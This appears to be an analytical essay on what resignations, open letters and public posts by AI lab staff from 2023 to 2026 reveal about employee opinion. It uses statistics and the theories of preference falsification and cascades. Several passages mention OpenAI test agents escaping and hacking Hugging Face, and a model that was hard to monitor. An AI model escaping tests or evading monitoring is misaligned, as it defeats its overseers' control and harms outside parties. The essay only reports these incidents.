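| Open letter, mostly OpenAI | June 2024 | Nearly four months after a tender offer | 12 days after OpenAI began to release former staff from nondisparagement terms |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | January 2025 | About a month after a tender offer | A week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model |
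| Brief by twelve former OpenAI staff | April 2025 | Over three months after a tender offer | During Musk's lawsuit |
| Calvin French-Owen, OpenAI | July 2025 | Left about a month after a one-year cliff | Two months after the launch of Codex, which French-Owen helped to build |
| Ilya Sutskever's deposition | October 2025 | Around the close of a tender offer | Compelled |
| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI | Written September 2025, public in December | Written before a tender offer, public two months after it | None obvious |
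| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | Same month as a tender offer | Days after the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Four months after a tender offer | As OpenAI began to test advertising |
| Alex Turner, DeepMind | Summer 2026 | Alphabet shares trade daily | After Google agreed a Pentagon contract |
| Bilal Chughtai, DeepMind | Summer 2026 | Alphabet shares trade daily | After AI agents escaped at OpenAI |
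| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Two months before first vesting | Weeks after incidents at both labs |

The dates for Sharma and Hitzig agree with *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns*, which puts Sharma's resignation on 9 February and Hitzig's in the same week. They worked at different companies and their complaints had little in common, though the close timing can make the resignations look like a wave.

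Seven of the accounts were volunteered, came mainly from former OpenAI staff and became public in 2024 or 2025. Three tender offers took place in those two years, and the three months after each add up to nine of the 24 months. If share sales had no effect, about 38% of the seven accounts, or two or three, should fall in those months.

The actual number is between one and four. Adler's account clearly counts. Cunningham's counts if it is dated to when Wired published the criticism, but not if it is dated to when Cunningham wrote to colleagues. Leike's and Kokotajlo's fall right at the three-month limit. By chance, four out of seven would happen about 24% of the time and one or none about 19% of the time, so either result is compatible with share sales having no effect.

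These percentages also assume that the accounts are independent, which they aren't. The first three came within three weeks of one another. Kokotajlo was involved in two of them and also signed the April 2025 brief.

The events column looks more impressive mostly because labs release new models every few weeks and have frequent controversies, so nearly any date would follow something. Adler spoke a week after DeepSeek's release and a month after OpenAI's tender offer, which fits both theories equally well. An event is more likely to be the cause if the speaker named it. Hitzig wrote about advertising, Turner about the Pentagon contract, and Chughtai and Coxon both mentioned incidents in which AI systems escaped from tests. This is decent evidence that events prompted some people to speak, though a person can have several reasons and mention only the most respectable one.

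French-Owen's case shows that the timing of a single departure can be misleading. French-Owen left OpenAI about a month after the one-year vesting cliff that applied to people hired in 2024, as the money theory predicts, but had already co-founded a company that sold for $3.2 billion, so the first portion of OpenAI equity was unlikely to affect the decision much. The account French-Owen then published was also largely favourable, and a contented employee had no need to wait for the cliff before publishing one.

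A larger sample could test the money theory properly. If people were twice as likely to speak in the three months after a sale as at other times, about 55% of accounts would fall in those months, compared with 38% if sales made no difference. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 65 independent accounts, chosen without regard to fame or to how well their dates fit a theory. The sample would also need more favourable accounts, because French-Owen is the only clearly favourable volunteer among the current thirteen, so tone can't be compared.

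Anthropic's lock-up is a better opportunity, because outsiders know the possible release dates in advance. A researcher could decide before mid-December 2026 what counts as a critical or favourable account, then record every such account from current and former Anthropic staff through the spring. They could do the same for OpenAI and DeepMind, whose staff face no such dates. A rise in criticism at Anthropic alone, especially from former employees with vested shares, would support the idea that money had been keeping people quiet. If criticism rose at all three labs after another model escaped, the escape would be the more likely explanation.

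## Mass statements signed by current staff

The accounts so far come from individuals and small groups, a tiny share of the people who have worked at these labs. A statement signed by hundreds of current employees includes people who would never write a resignation letter or call a journalist. In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed one, so selection can hardly distort the total. But high coverage helps only if people say what they think and were asked the question the reader cares about, and both are doubtful in this case.

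### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it and removed Greg Brockman as its chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. The directors gave staff almost no further explanation. On Sunday night they replaced Mira Murati, who had been interim chief executive for two days, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

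By Monday morning, staff were signing a letter to the board. According to Fortune (2023), they accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI, negotiating in bad faith and never producing evidence for their allegations. They demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes a passage showing that OpenAI's executives had already asked the board to resign. The signatories hedged their threat a little, writing that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, but said they would do so "imminently" if the directors stayed.

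| Time | Signatures | Share of about 770 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | More than 500 | 65% |
| Later on Monday | About 650 | 84% |
| Later still | 730 | 95% |
| End of Monday | 747 | 97% |
| Tuesday evening | All but 20 | 97% |

The first and last counts come from Today in the Markets, the middle two from OpenAI employees quoted by The Decoder (2023), and the figure of 747 from The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). OpenAI announced Altman's return on Tuesday night.

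Employees signed so fast that they briefly crashed Google Docs, according to Brockman's later account, summarised in Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. They cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and crowded into homes and backyards to decide what to do. Three of the most senior remaining executives, Murati, Brad Lightcap and Jason Kwon, led the effort to bring Altman back. Many signatories therefore knew that people with power over their careers wanted them to sign.

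Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). This account is second-hand and comes from an opponent, but it is plausible that two ousted founders would make such calls.

### What 97% of the staff agreed to

The letter shows that nearly everyone at OpenAI was willing to back Altman's return in public. Much of that support was probably sincere, because staff also showed it in ways that weren't needed to avoid being listed as dissenters. Colleagues replied with middle-finger emojis when Ilya Sutskever invited staff to a meeting with Shear, and most of the people in the building left. They also threw a party when Altman came back.

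OpenAI employees deciding whether to sign were choosing between Altman and a board that seemed ready to let the company collapse. Nobody asked them whether Altman was honest or whether OpenAI tested its models carefully enough. Someone with serious doubts about both could sign without contradicting themselves, and some well-placed employees did.

Sutskever wrote the memo accusing Altman of lying and was one of the directors who removed him. He then signed a letter demanding that the whole board resign, himself included. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides. He later testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

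Murati's name was first on the list, although she had supplied much of the evidence in Sutskever's memo. In 2026 the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit heard her say that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports.

Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, testified that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety (SarkariForms, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*). She left OpenAI at the end of 2024, when it dissolved her team.

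Campbell and Sutskever explained their signatures to a jury two and a half years later. People who have left a company may want to play down how firmly they once backed its chief executive. Sutskever's and Murati's doubts are better documented because both had expressed them before the firing.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's main AGI safety team with Sutskever, wrote on X that Monday that "the OpenAI board should resign", according to the Sun Journal. Six months later he resigned and accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, contrasted that month's turmoil with the unity of the previous November. Leike could have believed both that the directors had botched the firing and that the company was neglecting safety.

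A 97% signing rate across a company can hide a much lower rate in a small team. If all 20 employees who didn't sign had been among the roughly 30 AGI safety staff whom Daniel Kokotajlo counted, about two thirds of that group would not have signed. There is no particular reason to think this happened, and Campbell's signature shows that at least some safety staff signed.

### The share sale

Altman's removal also endangered a tender offer for OpenAI employees' shares. The offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, valued the company at $86 billion and was due to end in early December. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned.

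One employee said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which draws on a Business Insider report from that December. A former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech, summarising the same report, adds that Microsoft's promise to match everyone's pay was only verbal, and that one employee doubted it would make up for their lost equity. So the letter is poor evidence that 747 people were about to move to Microsoft, even though they threatened to.

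The share sale doesn't explain the whole letter, though. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, according to The Information, so at least 395 of the 770 had been there for nine months or less. OpenAI then applied a 12-month cliff to new hires, so these people, about half of the signatories, had no vested shares to sell to Thrive that December. They can't have signed for that money, but they did have future equity and prestigious jobs to protect.

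Wccftech also reports that "some" employees felt pressured to sign, which could mean five people or two hundred.

### How a visible list gathers names

The economist Timur Kuran studied why people publicly support things they privately dislike, a behavior he called preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that a person choosing what to say in public weighs the effect on the outcome, the effect on their reputation, and the satisfaction of being honest. In a large group, one person rarely changes the outcome, so the person weighs the satisfaction of being honest against the effect on their reputation, which depends on what everyone else is saying.

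At OpenAI, not signing became riskier with every signature. When 500 of the 770 employees had signed, a holdout was one of 270. By Monday night, a holdout was one of 23, and anyone with a staff directory could identify all 23. Holding out was also most dangerous if Altman won, and each new name made that more likely. Signing became safer as the list grew, since no board could dismiss nearly its entire workforce.

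Kuran's theory implies that nearly all of a company's employees can end up signing a letter that only a minority wants to sign. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 want to sign. Another 200 would rather not, but will once the list reaches 300, and 200 more will once it reaches 500. A further 150 give in at 700 and 120 at 850, while 30 will never sign. The list grows from 300 to 500, 700, 850 and finally 970, which is 97% of the staff.

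Now suppose the second group is slightly braver and holds out until the list reaches 350 names. The list stops at 300, so 30% of staff sign instead of 97%, even though nobody's opinion of the letter has changed. A secret ballot would have found 30% support in both cases.

Lists of signatures can also grow because people treat earlier signatures as evidence that signing is a good idea. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this kind of learning in a 1992 paper on informational cascades. In their model, people decide one after another whether to do something. Each person has a private hint about whether it is a good idea, and can see what earlier people chose but not their hints. If the first two say yes, the third should say yes even with an unfavorable hint, because the earlier choices suggest two favorable ones. Everyone after that is in the same position,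 so choices from the third person on add no new information.

If each hint is right 60% of the time, and people with evenly balanced evidence toss a coin, the group settles on the wrong choice about 37% of the time, no matter how many people join. If 750 people pooled their hints honestly and followed the majority, they would almost never be wrong.

Most of OpenAI's staff knew very little about why the board had acted, and copying others makes the most sense in that situation. Sutskever's and Murati's signatures must have looked the most informative, since the two of them had dealt with the board directly. A colleague would reasonably have concluded from Sutskever's signature that the case against Altman had collapsed. If Sutskever's testimony is right, he signed mainly because he had decided the company wouldn't survive without Altman, not because he had changed his mind about the memo.

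The two theories have different remedies. People who falsify their preferences know they disagree, so a secret ballot would reveal their disagreement. People in a cascade believe what they sign, so a secret ballot held after they had seen the list would repeat the same mistake.

Neither theory shows that OpenAI's staff secretly wanted Altman gone, and a clear majority probably wanted him back. More than 500 people had signed by Monday morning, when holdouts did not yet stand out, and the emojis and the party also suggest real support. The last 30 percentage points of signatures, which made the letter almost unanimous, are much weaker evidence of what those signers thought.

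### "Pacing the Frontier"

The next statement on a comparable scale, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped and hacked another company. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress. It doesn't ask anyone to pause or slow down now, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

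The statement had 1,134 signatories when it launched on 28 July. The website later showed 1,171, and Boero (2026), in *Plus de 1 200 salariés d'OpenAI, Google et Anthropic veulent ralentir l'IA*, reported more than 1,200 by the following afternoon. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list posted on GitHub on launch day, groups the launch signatories by employer: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere.

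The share of staff who signed is easiest to estimate for Anthropic. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, last updated in May 2026, gives a headcount of around 3,000, and the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. The 533 signatories are 18% of the first figure and 10% of the second. If the company grew steadily between those dates, it had about 4,200 employees at the end of July, and roughly 13% of them signed.

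OpenAI's headcount is less certain. The employees who signed at launch were 8% of its staff if it had 4,000 people, or 4% if it had 8,000. More signed later, and *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) puts the number at 394 in October. A share for DeepMind isn't worth calculating, because the list puts everyone under "Google", including a security executive from Google's cloud business. The 191 Google signatories are about 0.1% of the more than 180,000 people at Google's parent company.

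The 13% of Anthropic's staff who signed the statement are best read as a minimum count of those who agreed with it. The others may have disagreed, thought it too weak, disliked petitions, or never seen it before it was published. The total doesn't distinguish between these groups, so it would be equally wrong to describe the other 87% as opposed or the company as united.

#### Who could sign it

Employees could sign "Pacing the Frontier" without criticising their employer. "Pacing the Frontier" describes every company as under pressure not to slow down alone. A chief executive can comfortably endorse that claim because it attributes the problem to competition between companies.

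The list of names shows how much disagreement that wording could cover. Jacob Coxon signed it six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Amodei, who ran Anthropic, also signed. Other signers included Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had objected to the 2024 open letter from OpenAI and DeepMind staff, and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI fired that October. Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to the letter she wrote with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. An outsider could not tell from a signature alone whether the signer thought their own lab was careful or reckless.

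The optional comments are more revealing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. But only 76 of the 1,171 signatories (about 6%) commented, so the comments have the usual problems of volunteered accounts.

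Schulman also gave a reason for signing that fits Kuran's theory, saying the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. If many researchers privately worry that AI is moving too fast but each assumes colleagues don't, a public list of signatories can correct that assumption. The same mechanism that pushed reluctant people at OpenAI to sign in 2023 can also let people admit a view they already hold.

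#### The employers' approval

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the statement. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement" and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google did not immediately respond and Meta declined to comment. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an objection the same day, although Meta's chief scientist had signed. Signing therefore probably took more courage at Meta than at Anthropic, at least for people who knew Zuckerberg's views.

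An earlier statement without such backing drew few signatures from current staff. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six current Anthropic employees, four from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind among the signatories. None of the three companies' leaders signed.

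The number of Anthropic signatories rose from six to 533 in nine months. The boss's signature may explain some of the increase, but three other things also changed. One statement called for a prohibition, a much stronger demand than the other's request for tools; OpenAI's models had just broken out of a test; and Anthropic had grown. Two statements aren't enough to separate these causes, but a shift in private opinion alone is unlikely to explain a nearly ninetyfold increase.

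Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) signed anonymously, even though their chief executive's name was near the top. Some may have worried about their managers, and others about future employers, immigration officials or strangers on the internet. Huxiu reports suspicions that leading labs were trying to use regulation to change the rules after they began to fall behind, and some employees may have wanted to avoid that argument.

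### The letters about Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to blacklist Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Staff at two competitors, Google and OpenAI, responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. By 27 February, more than 300 people from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI had signed, some anonymously. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said preserved the same limits. In March, more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

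These signatories were asking their employers to risk a valuable customer for the sake of a rival. Neither company had endorsed the letter, so signing it is better evidence of strong views than signing "Pacing the Frontier". But 60 people are only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's staff, if it had 3,000 to 6,000 employees at the time. According to Curi, researchers complicated Anthropic's own attempts to make a deal with the Pentagon, so feelings about military work were clearly strong at more than one lab, but this doesn't show how many people shared them.

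The number of signatures is also a poor measure of which lab's staff dissent most. In February, about five people at Google signed for every one at OpenAI. In July, on a different subject, OpenAI had far more signatories than Google. Google has a much larger workforce and a longer history of protest over military contracts, while the July statement began among people worried about automated AI research.

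### Tests for the next statement

A reader can ask the same questions of any mass statement.

| Question | OpenAI letter, 2023 | Pentagon letter, February 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of staff signed? | 97% | Well under 1% at Google, perhaps 1–2% at OpenAI | 10–18% at Anthropic, perhaps 4–8% at OpenAI |
| What did it ask for? | Altman's return and a new board | Limits on military use of AI | Tools for pacing AI progress |
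| Could people keep their choice secret? | Those who refused were easy to identify | Signatories could be anonymous | Signatories could be anonymous |
| Where did the employer stand? | Executives led it and the board resisted | Neither company endorsed it | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |
| What did signing cost? | Little, once hundreds had signed | Some risk of annoying management | Very little at those two labs |
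| What did refusing cost? | Potentially a lot if Altman won | Almost nothing | Probably little |

The percentage of staff who signed a letter should be calculated only from those who had a chance to sign. If organisers passed the letter around one research department before publishing it, dividing by the company's total headcount will make support look too low, and dividing by the department's may make it look too high.

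If a statement is worded so that both the employer's harshest critic and its most loyal defender could sign it, as Coxon and Amodei did, the number of signatures can't measure how staff judge the company.

Secrecy has to protect the people who refuse to sign as well as those who sign. Refusers don't stand out when only 13% of a company has signed, even if every signatory is named, but when 97% has signed, the list of signatories makes the few refusers easy to identify. People therefore have the most reason to hide their disagreement when a statement is nearly unanimous, unless the votes were counted in secret.

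How much can be inferred from a single signature depends on the employer's stance and the consequences of signing or not signing. Suppose that 95% of the people who agree with a popular, management-backed letter would sign it, along with 60% of those who don't. A signature then multiplies the odds that the signer agrees by only about 1.6. If a letter puts people's careers at risk, perhaps 2% of those who agree would sign it and 0.02% of those who don't, so a signature multiplies the odds by 100. Each of 13 signatures on the second letter would be far better evidence of its signer's beliefs than each of 747 signatures on the first. Readers would still have to guess what everyone else believed, because 98% of the people who agreed with the second letter wouldn't have signed it.

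## Public criticism from people still employed

Most of the critics discussed so far had left their labs. Current employees who speak out risk their jobs, and at OpenAI in 2024 almost all public critics were former employees. By September 2026, however, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were criticising the AI race, and occasionally their own employers, under their own names.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

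On 4 June 2024, 13 people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whose charges Platformer found thin. The letter's list of signatories shows which of them were willing to be named.

| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

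All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. If current employees were just as likely as former ones to sign anonymously, all four would be among the six anonymous OpenAI signatories only about 4.5% of the time. With so few people, this could still be chance, but the signatories also wrote that some of them feared retaliation.

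Two people who had already left OpenAI stayed anonymous too, so fear of dismissal can't have been the only deterrent. They may have worried about their shares, their confidentiality agreements or their next employer.

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and later grew to about 1,700, according to Sherwood News. The four who signed were therefore between 0.2% and 0.5% of the staff.

An employee who disliked the letter could say so publicly much more comfortably than one who supported it. TIME reported that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI attacked it on X under his own name, calling it "a massive crack" in the trust that safety work needs. Among the current OpenAI employees named in that article or on the list of signatories, one opposed the letter and none supported it.

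Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. One signature is too few to show that DeepMind's staff were freer to speak, especially since the text names no company and the public controversy that spring was about OpenAI.

The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by blocking vested equity
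- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The last of these was the most radical. The signatories accepted that employees should try a proper anonymous process first, but wanted them to remain free to go public as long as no such process existed.

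OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and its own safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The signatories wanted a channel that also reached people outside the company.

### What Coxon's colleagues agreed with

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several of his colleagues publicly took his side while still working there. The most senior was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes both men at length.

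Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at Anthropic really do believe AI could kill everyone. He estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger, who kept his job, agreed with Coxon about the danger and the missing plan, but not that "neither company is acting responsibly". He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best". Coxon thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone, and had decided to leave the industry.

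Curi describes the episode as colleagues endorsing a man who had blasted Anthropic's safety practices. This is too strong for Hubinger, who endorsed Coxon's view of the danger but defended the company's conduct. Whether he counts as a critic of Anthropic depends on whether "we have no plan yet" is a criticism or a candid progress report. I am inclined to call it both, which makes a simple count of critics hard to trust.

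Hubinger also risked less than a signatory of the 2024 letter did, because he was publicly agreeing with his chief executive, Dario Amodei. Later that month he wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Amodei, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

Staff at OpenAI joined in the same week. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes three of them. Mikita Balesni named his employer and put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Jasmine Wang warned of the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself. Of the three, only Tomek Korbak criticised the company directly, writing that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

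Korbak's post is good evidence that on 11 September 2026 an OpenAI employee could criticise the company by name and expect to keep his job, but on 1 October news broke that OpenAI had fired all three.

### Why some researchers can speak

Curi attributes this outspokenness mostly to the bargaining power that comes with scarce skills, and also to favourable vesting and loose rules about posting on X. Competition for the best researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Many labs also began as idealistic research groups where people expected to argue openly. One OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation if they want to keep such people.

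Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesperson agreed that there was a lot of internal debate but said that the speed of technical progress ultimately drove the company's policies.

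The researchers and the administration source both had reasons to exaggerate employees' influence. Employees like to think they changed their company's position, and an official who dislikes the result may find it convenient to blame them. Still, the bills are public record, and a company that depends on a few hundred hard-to-replace people has reason to listen to them.

This explanation covers what Curi calls a "small cadre". It also works better for people who make models more capable than for people who test or monitor them, because a lab's revenue depends more directly on capability work. Korbak, Balesni and Wang all worked on safety and had strong records. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of the evaluation company Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. They still lost their jobs, although such records make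 it easier to find new ones.

### The October 2026 firings

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July escape, in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

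A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and posted their own accounts on X.

| Employee | Reason the employee reports hearing from OpenAI | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator | He was METR's technical contact, so talking to it was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared intellectual property, and removed sensitive details from documents |
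| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, before a security guard took his badge. The three also denied leaking concerns, published in The Information a month earlier, about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. Balesni said the stated reasons were a pretext and that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

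OpenAI rejected this, saying in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

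Reports differ on how much the firings had to do with METR. Forlini writes that OpenAI did not link them to communication with METR. The company told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of it. OpenAI has not published the details that would settle the question.

The three employees' accounts help OpenAI more than they may have intended. None of them reports being told that posts on X were the problem, and the reasons they were given all concern access to information or contact with outsiders. That doesn't clear the company, because an employer who wanted to punish critics would be unlikely to say so in an exit call.

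All three were outspoken, but that does not prove they were punished for speaking out. People whose job is to work with outside safety groups are more likely to speak publicly about safety, and they also have more chances to break rules about sharing information. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and 50 of them share sensitive material with outsiders. If 40 of those 50 are outspoken, along with 200 of the other 4,950, then outspoken people make up less than 5% of the staff. If the company fired people only for oversharing, and chose among those 50 without regard to their opinions, 80% of the people it fired would still be outspoken, on average.

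It matters more whether OpenAI also fires quiet employees for the same breaches. If half the staff have at some point opened an email they shouldn't have or told an outsider slightly too much, managers can find real violations by many employees and punish only the critics. OpenAI would then be telling the truth about the violations, and the three critics would be right about why it pursued them. Outsiders would need OpenAI's disciplinary records to tell whether this happened.

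Koch and two co-authors, including the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, saw a contradiction in a company promising evaluators "employee-like access" and then reportedly firing people for sharing information with evaluators. The criticism is reasonable, but a company can consistently want outside auditors and want to control what they receive.

Wang said the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, according to the radio station KFGO. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Two disputed cases in one year will make staff nervous, but a company with thousands of employees will dismiss some critics every year even if it treats everyone fairly.

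### Did the firings silence anyone?

Colleagues who wondered whether to post about safety had a reason to be more careful if they thought there was, say, a one-in-three chance that OpenAI had punished dissent, even if they didn't know which side was right.

Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They were in touch with people inside the company, but they were also arguing that the firings had done damage, and they named nobody who had stopped speaking. Forlini describes continued controversy among OpenAI's staff but quotes none of them. These accounts are weak evidence of how a workforce of thousands reacted.

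The letter is more useful on what OpenAI was like before October. The three wrote that employees had been able to raise concerns and disagree openly, and that the company had encouraged them to draw on outside experts. That is close to the culture of open criticism that the "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for two years earlier. People rarely praise a company that has just fired them, so this account deserves some weight, although describing a better past also makes the firings look worse.

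No one has published a count of critical posts by OpenAI staff before and after the firings. Comparing September with October would mislead, because Coxon's resignation had set off an unusual burst of posts. For example, if a group of employees wrote 10 critical posts in August, 40 in September and 20 in October, criticism would have halved after the firings but still be twice as common as in August. A fair test would track a fixed list of people, such as the OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name, and compare them with Anthropic's signatories over the same months. A fall at OpenAI alone would suggest that the firings reduced criticism.

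Criticism continued, and by late November people familiar with both labs were anonymously giving Axios far more specific warnings than the September posts had contained. Their anonymity is consistent with a workplace where employees are afraid to speak openly. But they were describing unreleased models, which few employees would discuss under their own names even at a company that let them voice opinions freely.

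### How many is "many"?

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that "many employees" at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills based this on "more than two dozen sources" familiar with the internal debates.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story and enough to show that the debate exists, but not enough to show how many employees are on each side. Some of the sources worked outside the companies. Even if there were 30 sources, all current employees who doubted the models, they would be only two or three in every thousand of the companies' combined staff, assuming that Anthropic had 5,300 people and OpenAI between 4,000 and 8,000.

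That calculation is slightly unfair to Mills, because the sources were also describing their colleagues. If each of the 30 sources spoke accurately for a separate group of 20 people who all shared the doubts, the total would be 600, or roughly 5% of the two workforces. But people who talk to the same reporter about the same debate probably know many of the same colleagues, so the sources could represent far fewer people than that. People also tend to discuss their fears with those who share them, so they may overestimate how common those fears are.

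The significance of "many employees" also depends on which group they come from. Suppose that 300 people at the two companies have worked closely enough with the unreleased models to judge them, and half of them think release would be unsafe. That would be extremely important, and "many employees" would be a reasonable description, even if well over 95% of all staff had no informed opinion. If the 150 doubters were instead spread across sales, recruiting and legal teams, the description would be just as accurate but far less worrying.

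The article's claims need different amounts of evidence. Mills reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and cites public results such as an Anthropic mathematician's use of an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This claim requires only that such models exist, and the support for it is strong. The report that "multiple" employees think executives are out of touch with the risks needs only a few people to be true. Only the claim about "many employees" depends on how large the group is.

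Axios's headline said that employees were sounding the alarm about models "too powerful to ever release", which went further than the article. The article reported that some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Someone who believes a model is unsafe today but fixable by spring would count among the "many" but disagree with the headline.

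Neither company disputed the description of its staff. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". These replies make it harder to dismiss the sources as a few cranks. But they are little evidence of how many employees are frightened, since a press office gains nothing by disputing the number.

The sources also took a risk. Anyone at OpenAI who discussed an unreleased model with a journalist that autumn knew the company had just fired three people over sensitive information, so the sources probably meant what they said. But the same risk will have kept other employees from talking, and those who thought the models were fine had little reason to take it, so the sources were probably more worried than employees overall.

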